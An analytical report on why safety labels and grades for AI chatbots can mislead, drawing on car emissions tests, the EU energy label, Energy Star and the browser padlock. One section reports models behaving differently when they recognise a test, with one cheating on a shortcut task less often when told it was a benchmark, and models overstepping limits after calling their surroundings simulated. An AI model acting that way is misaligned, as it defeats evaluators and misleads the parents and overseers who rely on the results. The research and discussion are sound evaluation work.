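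Repeating the laboratory test would not have revealed the excess pollution, because the cars behaved differently in the laboratory and repetition only reduces the effect of chance. Researchers at West Virginia University, working for the ICCT, found the pollution by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. According to e-mc2.gr's *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds*, the ICCT helped uncover the scandal.

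The EU then added road tests for nitrogen oxides and particles to the approval process for new models from September 2017. Roads are less predictable than laboratories, so regulators at first allowed cars to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides, and later tightened this. Diesels approved under these rules emit much less nitrogen oxide in normal driving than earlier models.

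The official fuel figure still comes from the laboratory, but it is now easier to check. According to the European Commission, new cars have had to carry fuel meters since 2021, and national authorities must test cars already in use to verify their official CO2 values. The European Environment Agency says the meter data is meant to keep the official values representative.

### Picking the best of ten scores

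AI companies have been able to improve a public score by choosing which result to publish. Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard, shows users two anonymous answers to the same question, asks which is better, and turns the votes into a score for each model. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that, despite this anonymity, models can overfit to the formats and subjects that are popular there.

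In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues found that a small group of companies could test many versions of a model privately and submit only the one they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most during the period studied. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On such a scale, a 100-point lead means voters prefer the model about 64% of the time. The researchers also entered several private versions of their own on the real leaderboard and found that a company could gain an advantage even when its versions were identical or nearly identical.

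Suppose a company makes ten versions of a chatbot, each of which would pass 70% of crisis conversations in the long run. It runs a safety test of 100 conversations on each version. Some will score higher than others by chance, and the best of the ten will score about 77% on average. The company can truthfully publish that score, although that version is no safer than the other nine.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed the study, saying that any company could test models before release and that it had published this policy in 2024. This answers part of the complaint about fairness, but letting every company pick its best score still inflates all the scores, especially those of companies that can afford to test many versions. New votes after release should correct some of the inflation that came from luck, provided the company releases the same model it tested.

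In April 2025, Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that it had adjusted for conversation on LMArena's leaderboard, where it ranked second. When LMArena added the version that the public could download, that version ranked 32nd. LMArena said that Meta should have been clearer about the adjustment, and LMArena changed its own rules. LMArena has since become a business that sells evaluations to AI companies, which gives it a conflict of interest that it did not have as a university project.

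ImpactBench and the Youth AI Safety Institute test products that are already on the market, so companies cannot hold back their bad results. A company could still prepare its product for ImpactBench's tests, because ImpactBench publishes its metrics and transcripts.

### Models that recognise a test

AI developers have reported for over a year that their models sometimes recognise when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 told safety researchers, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening" (Nolan, 2025, *‘I think you’re testing me’*). Developers now include measurements of evaluation awareness in their system cards, the technical reports they publish with new models.

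The simplest measure is the share of tests in which a model's written reasoning mentions that it may be in a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports this share for two kinds of test. In the first, OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models. In the second, the safety group Apollo Research put the model in invented situations designed to tempt it into deception or sabotage.

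| Setting | Model | Share showing awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Original coding tasks | Several models | 0.76% |
| Replayed coding tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| Replayed coding tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| Apollo's situations, very high reasoning effort | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| Apollo's situations, very high reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
| Apollo's situations, maximum reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% |

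Apollo concluded that the low rates of bad behaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way about the model's alignment, because the model showed so much awareness and testing lasted only three days. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* on 17 November 2026. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the card reports even more signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

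The rates do not rise with every new model. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo found awareness in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. That 43% is well above the 27.7% in the table, so a rate is hard to interpret without details of the version and the test. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it.

Anthropic therefore also looks at activity inside the model. In 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's reviewers linked the model's awareness of a test to a specific choice it made, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the system card gives little or no estimate of whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

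For a safety label, the effect of test awareness on behaviour matters more than the awareness itself. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured this effect directly in a small experiment, using a task that let a model cheat by taking a shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of behaviour. The older Fable 5.1 barely changed, going from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Telling a model about a test is also different from letting it work this out for itself.

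If a model does behave better when it recognises a test, the measured failure rate is a mixture of two rates:

measured rate = a × (rate when it recognises the test) + (1 − a) × (rate when it does not)

Suppose chatbot A fails in 20% of real crisis conversations and chatbot B in 12%. Each fails at the same rate in tests it doesn't recognise, but never in tests it does. If A recognises 60% of the tests and B only 10%, A will fail 8% of the tests and B 10.8%. A parent who followed a label based on these results would choose A, the chatbot that fails more often in real crises.

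Nobody has shown that consumer chatbots behave differently under test. The published figures come mostly from coding and elaborate tests of deception, and a chatbot may be less likely to suspect a test when a simulated teenager asks about homework. On the replayed tasks, GPT-6 Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. To check whether test awareness explained this, OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had mentioned a test. The reduction was then about 57%, so the awareness the models expressed does not seem to account for the improvement.

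Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is because, as OpenAI notes, a model that thinks nothing around it is real may become careless. The UK AI Security Institute could not tell how far this explained GPT-6 Astra's attacks on outside targets in the institute's simulations. But in earlier security incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before they overstepped their limits, so a model that believes its surroundings are simulated may still do real harm.

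Volkswagen cheated deliberately. Its engineers wrote the defeat device, the company hid it, and prosecutors could punish the people responsible. Evaluation awareness, by contrast, can arise without anyone planning it, as models get better at understanding their situation. Anthropic even tells Claude, in its published guidelines, to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Certifiers should ban deliberate defeat devices in chatbots, but a ban would not remove an ability the company never meant to create, so they would also have to measure how much a chatbot's behaviour changes when it thinks it is being tested.

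### What better tests would cost

Secret questions are the obvious defence against tuning. A tester could publish half of its questions and keep the rest private. If a chatbot passed 90% of the public questions and 75% of equally hard private ones, the 15-point difference would be a rough measure of tuning, much like the gap between a car's laboratory and road results. OpenAI does something similar when it tests whether attackers can persuade a model to give dangerous help. Half of the attacks come from an attacking model that OpenAI did not use to generate training data.

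Keeping test questions secret makes the tester's work harder to check. ImpactBench's outside experts could identify weak test conversations because they could read them. Parents would have to trust that a secret test was fair, and a company with a bad grade could not easily challenge it. Questions also stop being secret once a tester sends them to a company's servers, so the tester has to keep writing new ones. AI can draft these cheaply, but experts still need to review them, and some old questions must stay in the test so that scores from different years are comparable. Even a new question can look like a test, so secrecy does little to prevent evaluation awareness.

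Tests built from real conversations are harder for a model to recognise as tests. For its replayed coding tasks, OpenAI kept the earlier conversation and had the new model produce the final turn. When another model had to pick the original from each pair, it chose GPT-6 Astra's replay 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Awareness of being tested was far lower in the replays than in Apollo's invented situations, but still well above the rate in the original tasks.

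The main drawback is the risk to privacy. The most useful conversations for a child-safety label would be those in which a child discusses self-harm, and few families would want an outside laboratory to read them. If only the company can use them, outsiders must trust its choice of conversations. Replaying the final turn also can't show how a conversation would have developed if the new model had answered from the start.

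Monitoring after release avoids the problem of an artificial test because it measures what happens to real users. OpenAI now runs automated checks for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers use GPT-6 Astra with tools, such as a browser or a program that runs code, and says this has a "significant compute cost". The checks don't cover conversations without tools, which is how many teenagers talk to chatbots. Extending them to every message would cost more and put more private conversations under surveillance. The checks would also count failures only after they had reached someone.

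A label based on monitoring would contain no results on the day a product came out, when many families decide whether to use it. Those results can take years to arrive. In June 2026, the latest data from Europe's car meters available to the ICCT covered cars registered in 2023.

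## How grades lose their meaning

If a label's thresholds stay fixed while products improve, more and more products reach the top grade, until it no longer helps anyone choose. This label inflation can happen even when the test is fair and products behave the same in use as in the test. The European Union's energy label is the best-documented case.

### From A to A+++ and back

Since 1995, the EU has required household appliances to carry an energy efficiency label, originally graded from A to G. The thresholds were fixed. A washing machine, for instance, earned an A if it used no more than 0.19 kilowatt-hours of electricity per kilogram of laundry. By 2004, more than 80% of the washing machines sold were in class A, as Michel, Josephy and colleagues (2015) report in *Monitoring the washing machines market in Europe*. Because there was no higher grade, manufacturers advertised their more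 efficient machines as "A-10%" or "A-20%".

In 2010, the EU added A+, A++ and A+++ above the A on its energy label instead of making an A harder to get, and many products later reached those grades too. *Revising EU energy label* calls the last-minute decision "somehow traumatic".

| Date | Top grade | Washing machines in the top grade |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | A | Over 80% of EU sales |
| 2011 | A+++ | 14% of EU sales |
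| 2015 | A+++ | 55% of EU sales |
| 2018 | A+++ | 73% of EU sales |
| April 2021, after rescaling | A | 18% of models on a German price-comparison site |
| About 2025 | A | 90% of models in the EU's product database |

The 2015 figure comes from *Energy efficiency of White Goods in Europe* (Michel, Attali and Bush, 2016), and the 2018 figure comes from *The new energy label* (2019), a brochure by ZVEI, the German electrical industry's association. The last two rows count models rather than sales, so they aren't strictly comparable with the others.

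The extra grades were also less informative than they seemed. Each required an efficiency gain of only 12% or 13% over the one below it, barely more than the 10% the rules allowed for measurement error. Because the grade measured efficiency relative to capacity, manufacturers could reach a better one by making the drum bigger. An A+++ machine that held 8 kilograms could use nearly 30% more energy than a 6-kilogram machine with the same grade, although households washed less than 4 kilograms at a time on average. A chatbot grade based on failures per conversation would have a similar weakness. If a companion app halved its failure rate but persuaded children to talk to it three times as often, those children would experience more failures than before.

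The EU was also banning the least efficient appliances. From July 2014, every new fridge model had to be rated at least A+, so what looked like a top grade was the lowest grade a new model could have. By early 2021, more than 90% of products were labelled A+ or better, according to the EU's energy commissioner, quoted by EUbusiness.

Crowding may also have slowed improvement. Michel and colleagues found that in Switzerland, where shops sell much the same appliances as in the EU, innovation in dishwashers and ovens almost stopped for years while most products were in the top class. Across the EU, the average declared consumption of new washing machines stayed at about 226 kilowatt-hours a year from 2006 to 2010, then fell to 179 by 2015, after the plus grades arrived. A change in the test explains part of the fall.

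In March 2021, the EU began rescaling its energy label, resetting the thresholds to make the top grades hard to reach again. Fridges, dishwashers, washing machines and televisions went back to a plain A to G scale. Under the law, class A should be empty at the start, and most models should take at least ten years to reach it. The European Commission must also consider another rescaling once 30% of the units sold are in class A, or 50% are in A and B, if further technical progress is likely.

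The forecasts behind the new thresholds were too pessimistic for some products and too optimistic for others. *Energy efficiency of consumer electronics and household appliances in the European Union* (Schischke, Berwald and colleagues, 2021) reports counts of models on sale in Germany. Within weeks of the change, 42% of washing machines were already in A or B. Dishwashers were roughly as intended, with none in A and 1% in B, but most televisions were in G.

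The EU has also been slow to rescale. The European Commission's *Report on the Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2017/1369* (2026) says the first revisions took four to five years each and later ones have tended to take longer. Only six of 15 product groups have new scales so far, and the EU missed its 2023 deadline for ovens. The triggers for another rescaling depend on sales, but manufacturers don't have to enter sales figures in the EU's database. The Commission therefore needs other data to know when a trigger has been met.

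### How shoppers read the two scales

Researchers had warned about the plus grades before the grades appeared in shops. In *Dynamic Adjustment of Eco-labeling Schemes and Consumer Choice*, Heinzle and Wüstenhagen (2012) report an experiment in which people from German households chose between televisions. One group saw the old A to G label, and the other saw a label with A+, A++ and A+++ added. Energy efficiency mattered less to the group that saw the plus grades. The groups were small, at 90 and 97 people, and the plus grades were unfamiliar at the time, which may explain part of the result.

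*Effects of rescaling the EU energy label on household preferences* (Faure, Guetlein and Schleich, 2021) tested the return to an A to G scale with 1,099 people in Germany. Participants imagined that their fridge had broken down, then chose between two fridges six times. The fridges differed in price, size, warranty, customer rating and energy grade. One group saw grades of A+, A++ and A+++, a second saw the same three levels labelled G, E and B, and a third saw both labels.

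| Label shown | Extra that people would pay for the best grade over the worst | Predicted market share of the best grade |
|---|---|---|
| A+++ to D | €331 | 37% |
| A to G | €564 | 53% |
| Both | €331 | 37% |

The new label made the best fridges more attractive but did not change how people valued the middle grade. A G looks much worse than an A+, and the gap between B and G looks wider than the gap between A+++ and A+. Some of the effect may therefore depend on the letters the researchers chose. In practice, an A+++ fridge could become a B, a C or even a D.

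People can react more strongly to a label without judging the product more accurately. In 2015, the average A+++ fridge used about 50 kilowatt-hours a year less than the average A++ fridge. At €0.30 per kilowatt-hour, that saves €150 over ten years. Participants valued this step at €232 under the old label and €448 under the new one. People tend to overstate what they would pay in hypothetical choices, and some may value the environmental benefit, but the new label could also have led participants to overestimate the saving.

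The new label's benefit disappeared in the third group, which saw both labels. This is the best evidence on what happens while two scales coexist. Faure and colleagues suggest that people may dismiss inconsistent information, although the experiment did not measure confusion directly. They recommend keeping any overlap short. The study was a survey experiment from 2018, so it doesn't show what shoppers did when the labels changed, although the European Commission cites it as research on actual market data from 2021.

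When the EU changed its energy labels, a fridge could arrive with both the old and new labels in the box. Shoppers could not convert one grade into the other because the EU had changed the tests as well as the thresholds. ECC Belgium's *European energy labels*, a consumer advice page, told them there was no sense in comparing the two.

### Products that just pass

A company whose product falls just short of a threshold can gain a lot from a small improvement, but once the product is well above the threshold, improving it further brings no added benefit from the label. Products therefore tend to bunch just above the threshold.

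Houde (2018), in *Bunching with the Stars*, found this pattern among US fridges with the Energy Star seal for energy efficiency. Manufacturers offered models that clustered at the seal's requirement and charged extra for them. The extra charge matched what buyers were willing to pay for the seal on average, so manufacturers captured much of its value. Houde (2018), in *The Incidence of Coarse Certification*, adds that this kind of seal may crowd out higher-quality products.

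Some buyers make it profitable for manufacturers to bunch products at the cutoff for a label. In *How Consumers Respond to Environmental Certification and the Value of Energy Information*, Houde (2014) estimated that some fridge buyers would pay far more for the seal than the energy savings were worth. Others paid attention to electricity costs but not to the seal, and a third group responded to neither. The first group relied on the seal in place of more accurate but more complicated information, so manufacturers had little reason to offer them more than a fridge that just qualified.

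Bunching changes what people can learn from a seal. Suppose that 100 chatbots respond well to between 50% and 100% of crisis messages, spread evenly over that range, and that a certifier gives a seal to those that reach 90%. At first, 20 chatbots qualify. The companies whose chatbots score between 80% and 90% then improve them to exactly 90%, which adds another 20. Later, the companies with the 20 best chatbots realise that they get no extra credit for exceeding 90%, and they cut costs until their chatbots fall to 90% too.

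| Stage | Chatbots with the seal | Average failure rate with the seal | Average failure rate without it | Average failure rate overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before companies respond | 20 | 5% | 30% | 25% |
| Near misses improve | 40 | 7.5% | 35% | 24% |
| The best companies cut back | 40 | 10% | 35% | 25% |

By the last stage, a chatbot with the seal fails twice as often as a sealed chatbot did at the start, though the certifier's standard hasn't changed. The seal still separates better chatbots from worse ones, but the market is no safer than before. A real market might stop at the second stage, where the seal has done some good. Companies with other reasons to make excellent chatbots, such as fear of lawsuits, would not cut back.

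When many products bunch near the cutoff, chance also decides a large share of the results. If the certifier's test has 100 conversations, a chatbot whose true rate is 88% will reach the 90% cutoff about one time in three.

### When a coarse grade reveals more than an exact score

Publishing exact scores would remove the threshold and the reason to stop there. But if certification is voluntary, exact scores can deter companies from applying. *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2018) shows that the public can learn more from a few broad grades, because companies of middling quality are more willing to take part.

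Suppose that companies' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that certification costs $40,000. A company earns $1,000 for each point that parents add to their estimate of its score. If the certifier publishes exact scores, only companies that score 80 or more will apply. The rest average 40, so certification raises parents' estimate of a company that scores 80 by 40 points, which is just enough to cover the fee. Parents know the exact scores of the top fifth but can only guess 40 for the others, so their estimates are off by an average of 16 points across all companies.

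Now suppose the certifier announces only whether a company scored at least 50. Companies that pass average 75 and the others average 25, so passing is worth $50,000 and every company that can pass applies. Parents no longer know any company's exact score, but the average error in their estimates falls to 12.5 points.

This result depends on the cost of certification. If certification cost $10,000, every company with a score above 20 would publish it, and parents' average error would be only one point, so exact scores would be much better than coarse grades. Coarse grades are most useful when certification is voluntary and expensive compared with what a company gains from it. The certifier in this example wants to inform the public, unlike Lizzeri's, which withheld information to increase its own income.

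ImpactBench and the Youth AI Safety Institute choose which products to test, so they don't need coarse grades to attract companies. They may still want coarse grades to avoid false precision. On ImpactBench's sample label, for example, two models got the same or different overall grades depending on how the team weighted its benchmarks.

### Several labels at once

Harbaugh, Maxwell and Roussillon (2011), in *Label Confusion*, studied what happens when buyers don't know exactly what standard a label requires. A buyer who sees an unfamiliar seal on a product with a bad reputation can conclude either that the product is better than people think or that the seal is easy to get. They call the second inference the Groucho effect, after Groucho Marx's joke that he would not join any club that would have him as a member.

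Suppose a parent thinks an unfamiliar seal is equally likely to be strict or lax, and that a chatbot with a bad reputation has a 5% chance of earning a strict seal and a 60% chance of earning a lax one. If the parent sees the seal on that chatbot, the probability that the seal is lax rises from 50% to 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.05), or about 92%. A company that has fixed its chatbot will therefore find it hard to prove this with an unfamiliar seal. Parents may also trust better chatbots less if they carry the same seal.

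Additional labels make the problem worse. Each company can choose the label it can get most easily, so buyers can't tell whether a product without a particular label failed the test or its maker chose another label. Harbaugh and colleagues suggest making labels mandatory or promoting one label until buyers know what it means.

Parents looking for AI safety ratings can already find letter grades from ImpactBench, five risk levels from the Youth AI Safety Institute and four similar-looking seals from kidSAFE. These schemes examine different things, so their results can differ without any being wrong, and a company could truthfully advertise whichever result was most flattering.

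### AILuminate's moving scale

AILuminate is a chatbot safety benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium. Its contributors came from universities and from companies such as Google, Meta and Nvidia (Mattson, Liang and Vanschoren, *AILuminate*, 2025). An automatic evaluator, built from several AI models, checks whether each response violates a written safety standard. The first version left out hazards that appear only in long or repeated conversations.

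Each chatbot gets one of five grades, based on the share of its responses that violate the standard. The top grade, Excellent, has a fixed threshold. The other four are set relative to a "reference model", which MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* defines as a composite of the two best-performing open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. These are fairly small models that anyone can download. The table applies MLCommons' thresholds to two hypothetical references.

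| Grade | Violating responses | If the reference violates in 4% | If the reference violates in 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% |
| Very Good | Less than 0.5 times the reference | 0.1% to 2% | 0.1% to 0.5% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference | 2% to 6% | 0.5% to 1.5% |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times the reference | 6% to 12% | 1.5% to 3% |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference | Above 12% | Above 3% |

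Suppose a chatbot gives violating responses 1.8% of the time and never changes, while the reference starts at 4% and halves every six months. If MLCommons updates the reference each time, the chatbot's grade falls from Very Good to Good, then Fair, then Poor in 18 months. A parent who saw only the grades might think the chatbot had become dangerous. If MLCommons keeps the original reference instead, even an ordinary chatbot that improves at the same pace will reach Very Good within a year, and that grade will become as crowded as A+++.

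The scale also loses a grade once the reference violates the standard in only 0.2% of responses. Half of that is 0.1%, which is the threshold for Excellent, so no product can be graded Very Good.

AILuminate's first results, from December 2024, were well spread out. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models earned Very Good, OpenAI's GPT-4o earned Good, and no model reached Excellent. Companies have since replaced those models, so these results can't show how many of today's models would share the same grade.

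### Fixed, relative and rescaled grades

A fixed threshold is the easiest to interpret. For example, the Youth AI Safety Institute's 95% minimum for recognising clear disclosures of a crisis would mean the same next year as it does now. Companies also know what they have to achieve. The drawback is that products could quickly crowd into the top grade. Suppose each grade requires half the failure rate of the grade below, and failure rates halve every six months. Every chatbot would then rise one grade in that time, and one that started at D would reach A in a year and a half.

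However, fast improvement is not certain, and it may not cover every kind of safety. In early 2026, the average model failed nearly half of KORA's scenarios, so a demanding fixed scale for child safety would have placed it well below the top grade.

A relative threshold avoids crowding as long as the tester keeps updating the reference. It helps a buyer who has already decided to get a chatbot and only wants to know which is safest, but it can't show whether the safest one is safe enough. MLCommons defines Good as a "competitive level of safety" given the present state of the art. If most chatbots handled crises badly, a typical one would still be rated Good.

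Rescaling combines fixed thresholds with occasional resets. The EU's pace would be far too slow for AI. If failure rates halved every six months, they would fall to between 1/256 and 1/1,024 of their starting level in the four to five years the EU needed to revise a label. An AI tester could move much faster because it can change the grades on a web page overnight, whereas some manufacturers complained that they had to relabel appliances already in transit.

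Regrading the old products would be the difficult part. A tester that keeps the raw scores and the same test can recalculate every grade at once, so that two scales never appear side by side. If the tester has also replaced its questions, it has to retest the old products or remove their grades. Frequent resets can also mislead people. A parent who remembers that a chatbot had an A in March may not realise that its B in September is on a harder scale.

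### When a crowded top grade is correct

If most products have an A, it may be because they have become good. Fridges improved so much under the EU's policies that by 2016 the least efficient ones on the market were nearly 60% more efficient than the 1994 average. In *How effective are EU MEPS and energy labels for cold appliances*, Schleich, Durand and Brugger estimate that labels and minimum standards together raised the market share of fridges with A+ or better by 15 to 38 percentage points. The share of these fridges was also rising by 5 to 10 points a year without the policies, so the label didn't cause all of the improvement.

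Counting A grades doesn't show whether products have improved. In each of two hypothetical markets, 90 out of 100 chatbots have an A. In the first, companies have tuned their chatbots to the test, and only 38 of the 90 are safe. In the second, companies have fixed the underlying problems, and 89 of the 90 are safe. A parent who picks a chatbot with an A has a 42% chance of getting a safe one in the first market and a 99% chance in the second. A tester could find out which market it was in by retesting A-rated chatbots with new questions while keeping the threshold for an A the same.

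In the first market, rescaling alone would not help. If the tester raised the threshold but kept the same questions, companies could tune their chatbots a little more and get their A grades back.

In the second market, rescaling could do harm. Using less energy is always worth something, so a harder scale for fridges still rewards a real benefit. But a safety risk can become so small that the remaining differences hardly matter to a buyer. If one chatbot gave dangerous advice in one in ten million crisis conversations and another in one in five million, a new scale might give the safer one an A and the other a C. Parents might then reject the C-rated chatbot even if it was better for their child in every other way.

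How safe a product needs to be depends on the harm and on how many people use it. With ten million crisis conversations a day, the first of these two chatbots would give dangerous advice about once a day and the second about twice. A family choosing between them could reasonably ignore the difference, but a regulator responsible for all those conversations might not.

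## What people take a label to mean

Even an accurate, up-to-date grade can mislead people who think it covers something else. The best-studied example is the padlock that web browsers used to show beside a site's address. The padlock meant that the browser had encrypted the connection, so nobody in between could read or alter what the user sent. A fraudulent shop could also have a padlock, so shoppers who took it as a sign that the site's owner was honest could end up sending their card numbers to a thief.

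### What people thought the padlock meant

*It builds trust with the customers* (von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark) reports a survey by Google researchers of 1,880 American users of Google's Chrome browser. One question asked what the padlock meant and allowed several answers. While 70% chose the correct answer, that the connection was secure, 74% chose "the website is secure", and 51% thought the padlock meant it was safe to enter data on the site.

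Only 11% chose the correct meaning and nothing else. Another 59% chose it along with incorrect ones, and 30% did not choose it. The 11% is a strict measure, because a single extra tick counted as a misunderstanding. But a fraudulent shop can exploit those extra beliefs even in people who know about the encryption.

Earlier in the survey, participants had looked at a mock-up of an unfamiliar online shop. With the padlock, 74% said they would probably continue with an order, compared with 50% when the same shop had no icon. Among people who mentioned the padlock when they explained their answers, 88% of those who misunderstood it found the shop trustworthy, compared with 75% of the rest.

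Participants then saw the panel that opens when a user clicks the padlock, which said that the connection was secure. Among people who had noticed that the padlock was missing, the share who would continue with the order rose from 17% to 78%. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues recommend explaining connection security in such a panel because it has more room for precise wording. However, their result shows only that the panel reassured people. It does not show that they understood it. A fraudulent shop with an encrypted connection would have had the same statement.

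People may also misread a label without realizing it. RTÉ published another survey, in which 463 people answered a question about the Chrome padlock. Of these, 63% said they knew or thought they knew what it meant, but only 7% gave the correct meaning.

### How padlocks spread to phishing sites

A phishing site imitates a bank, shop or email service to steal passwords. The site needed a certificate to show a padlock, and the most common kind proves only that the applicant controls the site's address. Some providers issue this kind for free. The table's figures for 2016 to 2018 come from Anderson's *49% of All Phishing Sites Have SSL Certificates and Display Green Padlock*, and the last figure comes from APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 1st Quarter 2021* (2021). The security company PhishLabs collected the data for both.

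| Period | Phishing sites with an encrypted connection | Highest possible likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2016 | About 5% | 20 |
| Late 2017 | About 25% | 4 |
| Early 2018 | 35% | 2.9 |
| Third quarter of 2018 | 49% | 2.0 |
| First quarter of 2021 | 83% | 1.2 |

The last column assumes that every honest site had a padlock. Many did not, especially in the early years, so the true ratios were lower. By 2021, a padlock was at most very weak evidence that a site was honest.

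The certifiers had not lowered their standards, and the padlock's meaning had not changed. But visitors read it as a sign of honesty, which gave criminals a good reason to get one. In an experiment by Ma and others, cited by von Zezschwitz and colleagues, more people clicked on phishing links or entered passwords on phishing sites when they saw signs of encryption. In 2019, the FBI warned the public in *Cyber Actors Exploit 'Secure' Websites In Phishing Campaigns* not to trust a site just because it had a lock icon.

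A similar thing could happen with AI. If parents took a data-protection seal as a sign that a companion app behaved well, makers of badly behaved apps would have a reason to get the seal. They could meet all its requirements without changing what their apps say to children.

### Company names in the address bar

Browser makers also tried to show users who ran a site. A company could get an "extended validation" certificate by proving its legal identity, and most browsers then displayed its legal name next to the address. This was closer to what a shopper wanted to know than whether the connection was encrypted.

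*The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people used these names. For two weeks in January 2019, Chrome hid the names from 1% of its users and kept showing them to another 1%, with millions of users in each group. If people had relied on the names, those who no longer saw them should have become more cautious.

People submitted forms at a rate of about 43% whether or not they saw a company name, and both groups accepted Chrome's offer to fill in saved card details about 56% of the time. The main difference was that people who saw the name were more likely to open the panel behind it, though they did so on only 0.25% of page loads, compared with 0.02% in the other group.

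The experiment removed names from genuine sites, so it resembled an attack that uses a perfect copy of a site. A missing name might matter more when something else looks wrong, but people often overlook other warning signs too. In a survey, Thompson and colleagues showed 1,180 Americans a Google login page whose address began "accounts.google.com" but belonged to tinyurl.com. When asked to identify the website, 85% said it was Google and 13% gave the right answer. The researchers emphasised the true address in several ways, but none significantly changed how comfortable people felt about logging in.

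The verified name could also mislead the few people who read it. One researcher obtained a certificate for a company called "Identity Verified", which a browser would have displayed as if it were the result of a check. Another registered a company called "Stripe, Inc." in a different American state from the well-known payments firm of that name.

The padlock survey could not measure how many people ignore a label in ordinary use, because its questions prompted respondents to think about trust and security. The field experiment could measure this, but it did not show what people thought the names meant. A new AI label would need to be tested with both a survey and a field experiment.

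### Why Chrome dropped the padlock

Chrome 77 moved company names out of the address bar, a change announced in *Upcoming Change to Chrome's Identity Indicators* (O'Brien, 2019). The padlock stayed for four more years. Google had redesigned it in 2016 because many people misunderstood it, but the later survey still found that only 11% of respondents knew exactly what it meant. *An Update on the Lock Icon* (Chromium Blog, 2023) announced that Chrome would replace it with a settings symbol that September. By then, more than 95% of page loads in Chrome on Windows used encryption, and so did nearly all phishing sites.

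Chrome no longer marked secure connections but continued to mark unencrypted pages as insecure. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) announced that Chrome would strengthen this warning in October 2026 by asking users for permission before it first opened any public site without encryption.

Warning only about unencrypted connections works well because a browser can check every connection as it opens a page. No certifier can check chatbots so thoroughly. If a certifier put warnings only on chatbots it had found to be unsafe, parents would have to work out whether a chatbot without a warning had passed or had never been tested.

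### Do more detailed labels work better?

Labels can confuse people even when they have more room for words than a small icon does. Smartphone users have trouble with the privacy labels in app stores, even apart from the labels' inaccuracy. Zhang and colleagues interviewed 24 iPhone users for *How Usable Are iOS App Privacy Labels?* (2022) and found that the structure of Apple's labels confused people, some of the terms were unfamiliar, and people could not easily connect the labels with their phones' privacy settings. For example, one heading is "Data Used to Track You". Apple uses "track" mainly to mean combining an app's data with other companies' data for advertising, but a reader could easily think it refers to location.

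For *Data Safety vs. App Privacy* (2024), Lin and colleagues interviewed 12 iPhone users and 12 Android users to compare Apple's labels with Google's. Participants found Google's categories more intuitive, but most missed important details because they did not open the collapsed sections. They were also surprised by what Google's definitions left out. For example, data a developer passes to a contractor does not count as "shared".

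Interviews with 24 people can show how readers misunderstand a label, but not how often they do. Emami-Naeini and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,371 people about security labels for smart-home devices. Participants saw individual facts from a proposed label and rated how each affected the risk of owning the device. They mostly understood which facts raised the risk and which lowered it. For example, they saw more risk when told that the company sold their data.

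Participants found the average time a company took to fix security flaws harder to interpret. The researchers had intended one month to be reassuring, but participants tended to think it was too long, which is reasonable for someone who doesn't know how long other companies take. Numbers on an AI label could cause the same difficulty. A parent might be impressed by a chatbot that recognises 95% of clear disclosures of a crisis, without knowing that this is the minimum the Youth AI Safety Institute currently accepts.

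Singapore's card and the AI Nutrition Label use plain words and familiar letters, which should make them easier to understand. But IMDA interviewed chatbot users about what they wanted to know, not what they would understand from a finished card. Neither IMDA nor the MIT Media Lab appears to have published a comprehension test of its label.

Such a test would be cheap. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues paid participants 85 cents each, roughly $1,600 in total, for a survey that typically took about six minutes. For a similar sum, IMDA could show people a finished card and ask three questions to which the correct answer would usually be no: whether anyone outside the company had checked the card, whether it covered the underlying model, and whether the company had to publish bad test results.

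### Do labels make people trust AI?

Most research on AI labels has examined whether people trust a labelled system more, rather than what they think the label means. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed another 302. A certification label increased people's stated trust in AI and their willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high. The interviews suggested that a label could ease worries about privacy more readily than those about performance.

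*In Seal We Trust?* (Wischnewski et al., 2024) found no such general increase, although people who trusted the institution behind a seal trusted the AI system more. Wischnewski and other researchers then compared two kinds of assurance, a certificate and a mathematical proof, in a study of automated investment advisers.

Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, asked 520 people in Germany to imagine they had inherited €100,000 and to decide how much of it to let an online bank's adviser invest. Some had a human adviser, and the others had an AI called FinBot. One of the AI groups was told nothing about how FinBot had been checked. Another read that TÜV, an organisation well known in Germany for inspecting cars, had certified that FinBot followed appropriate processes.

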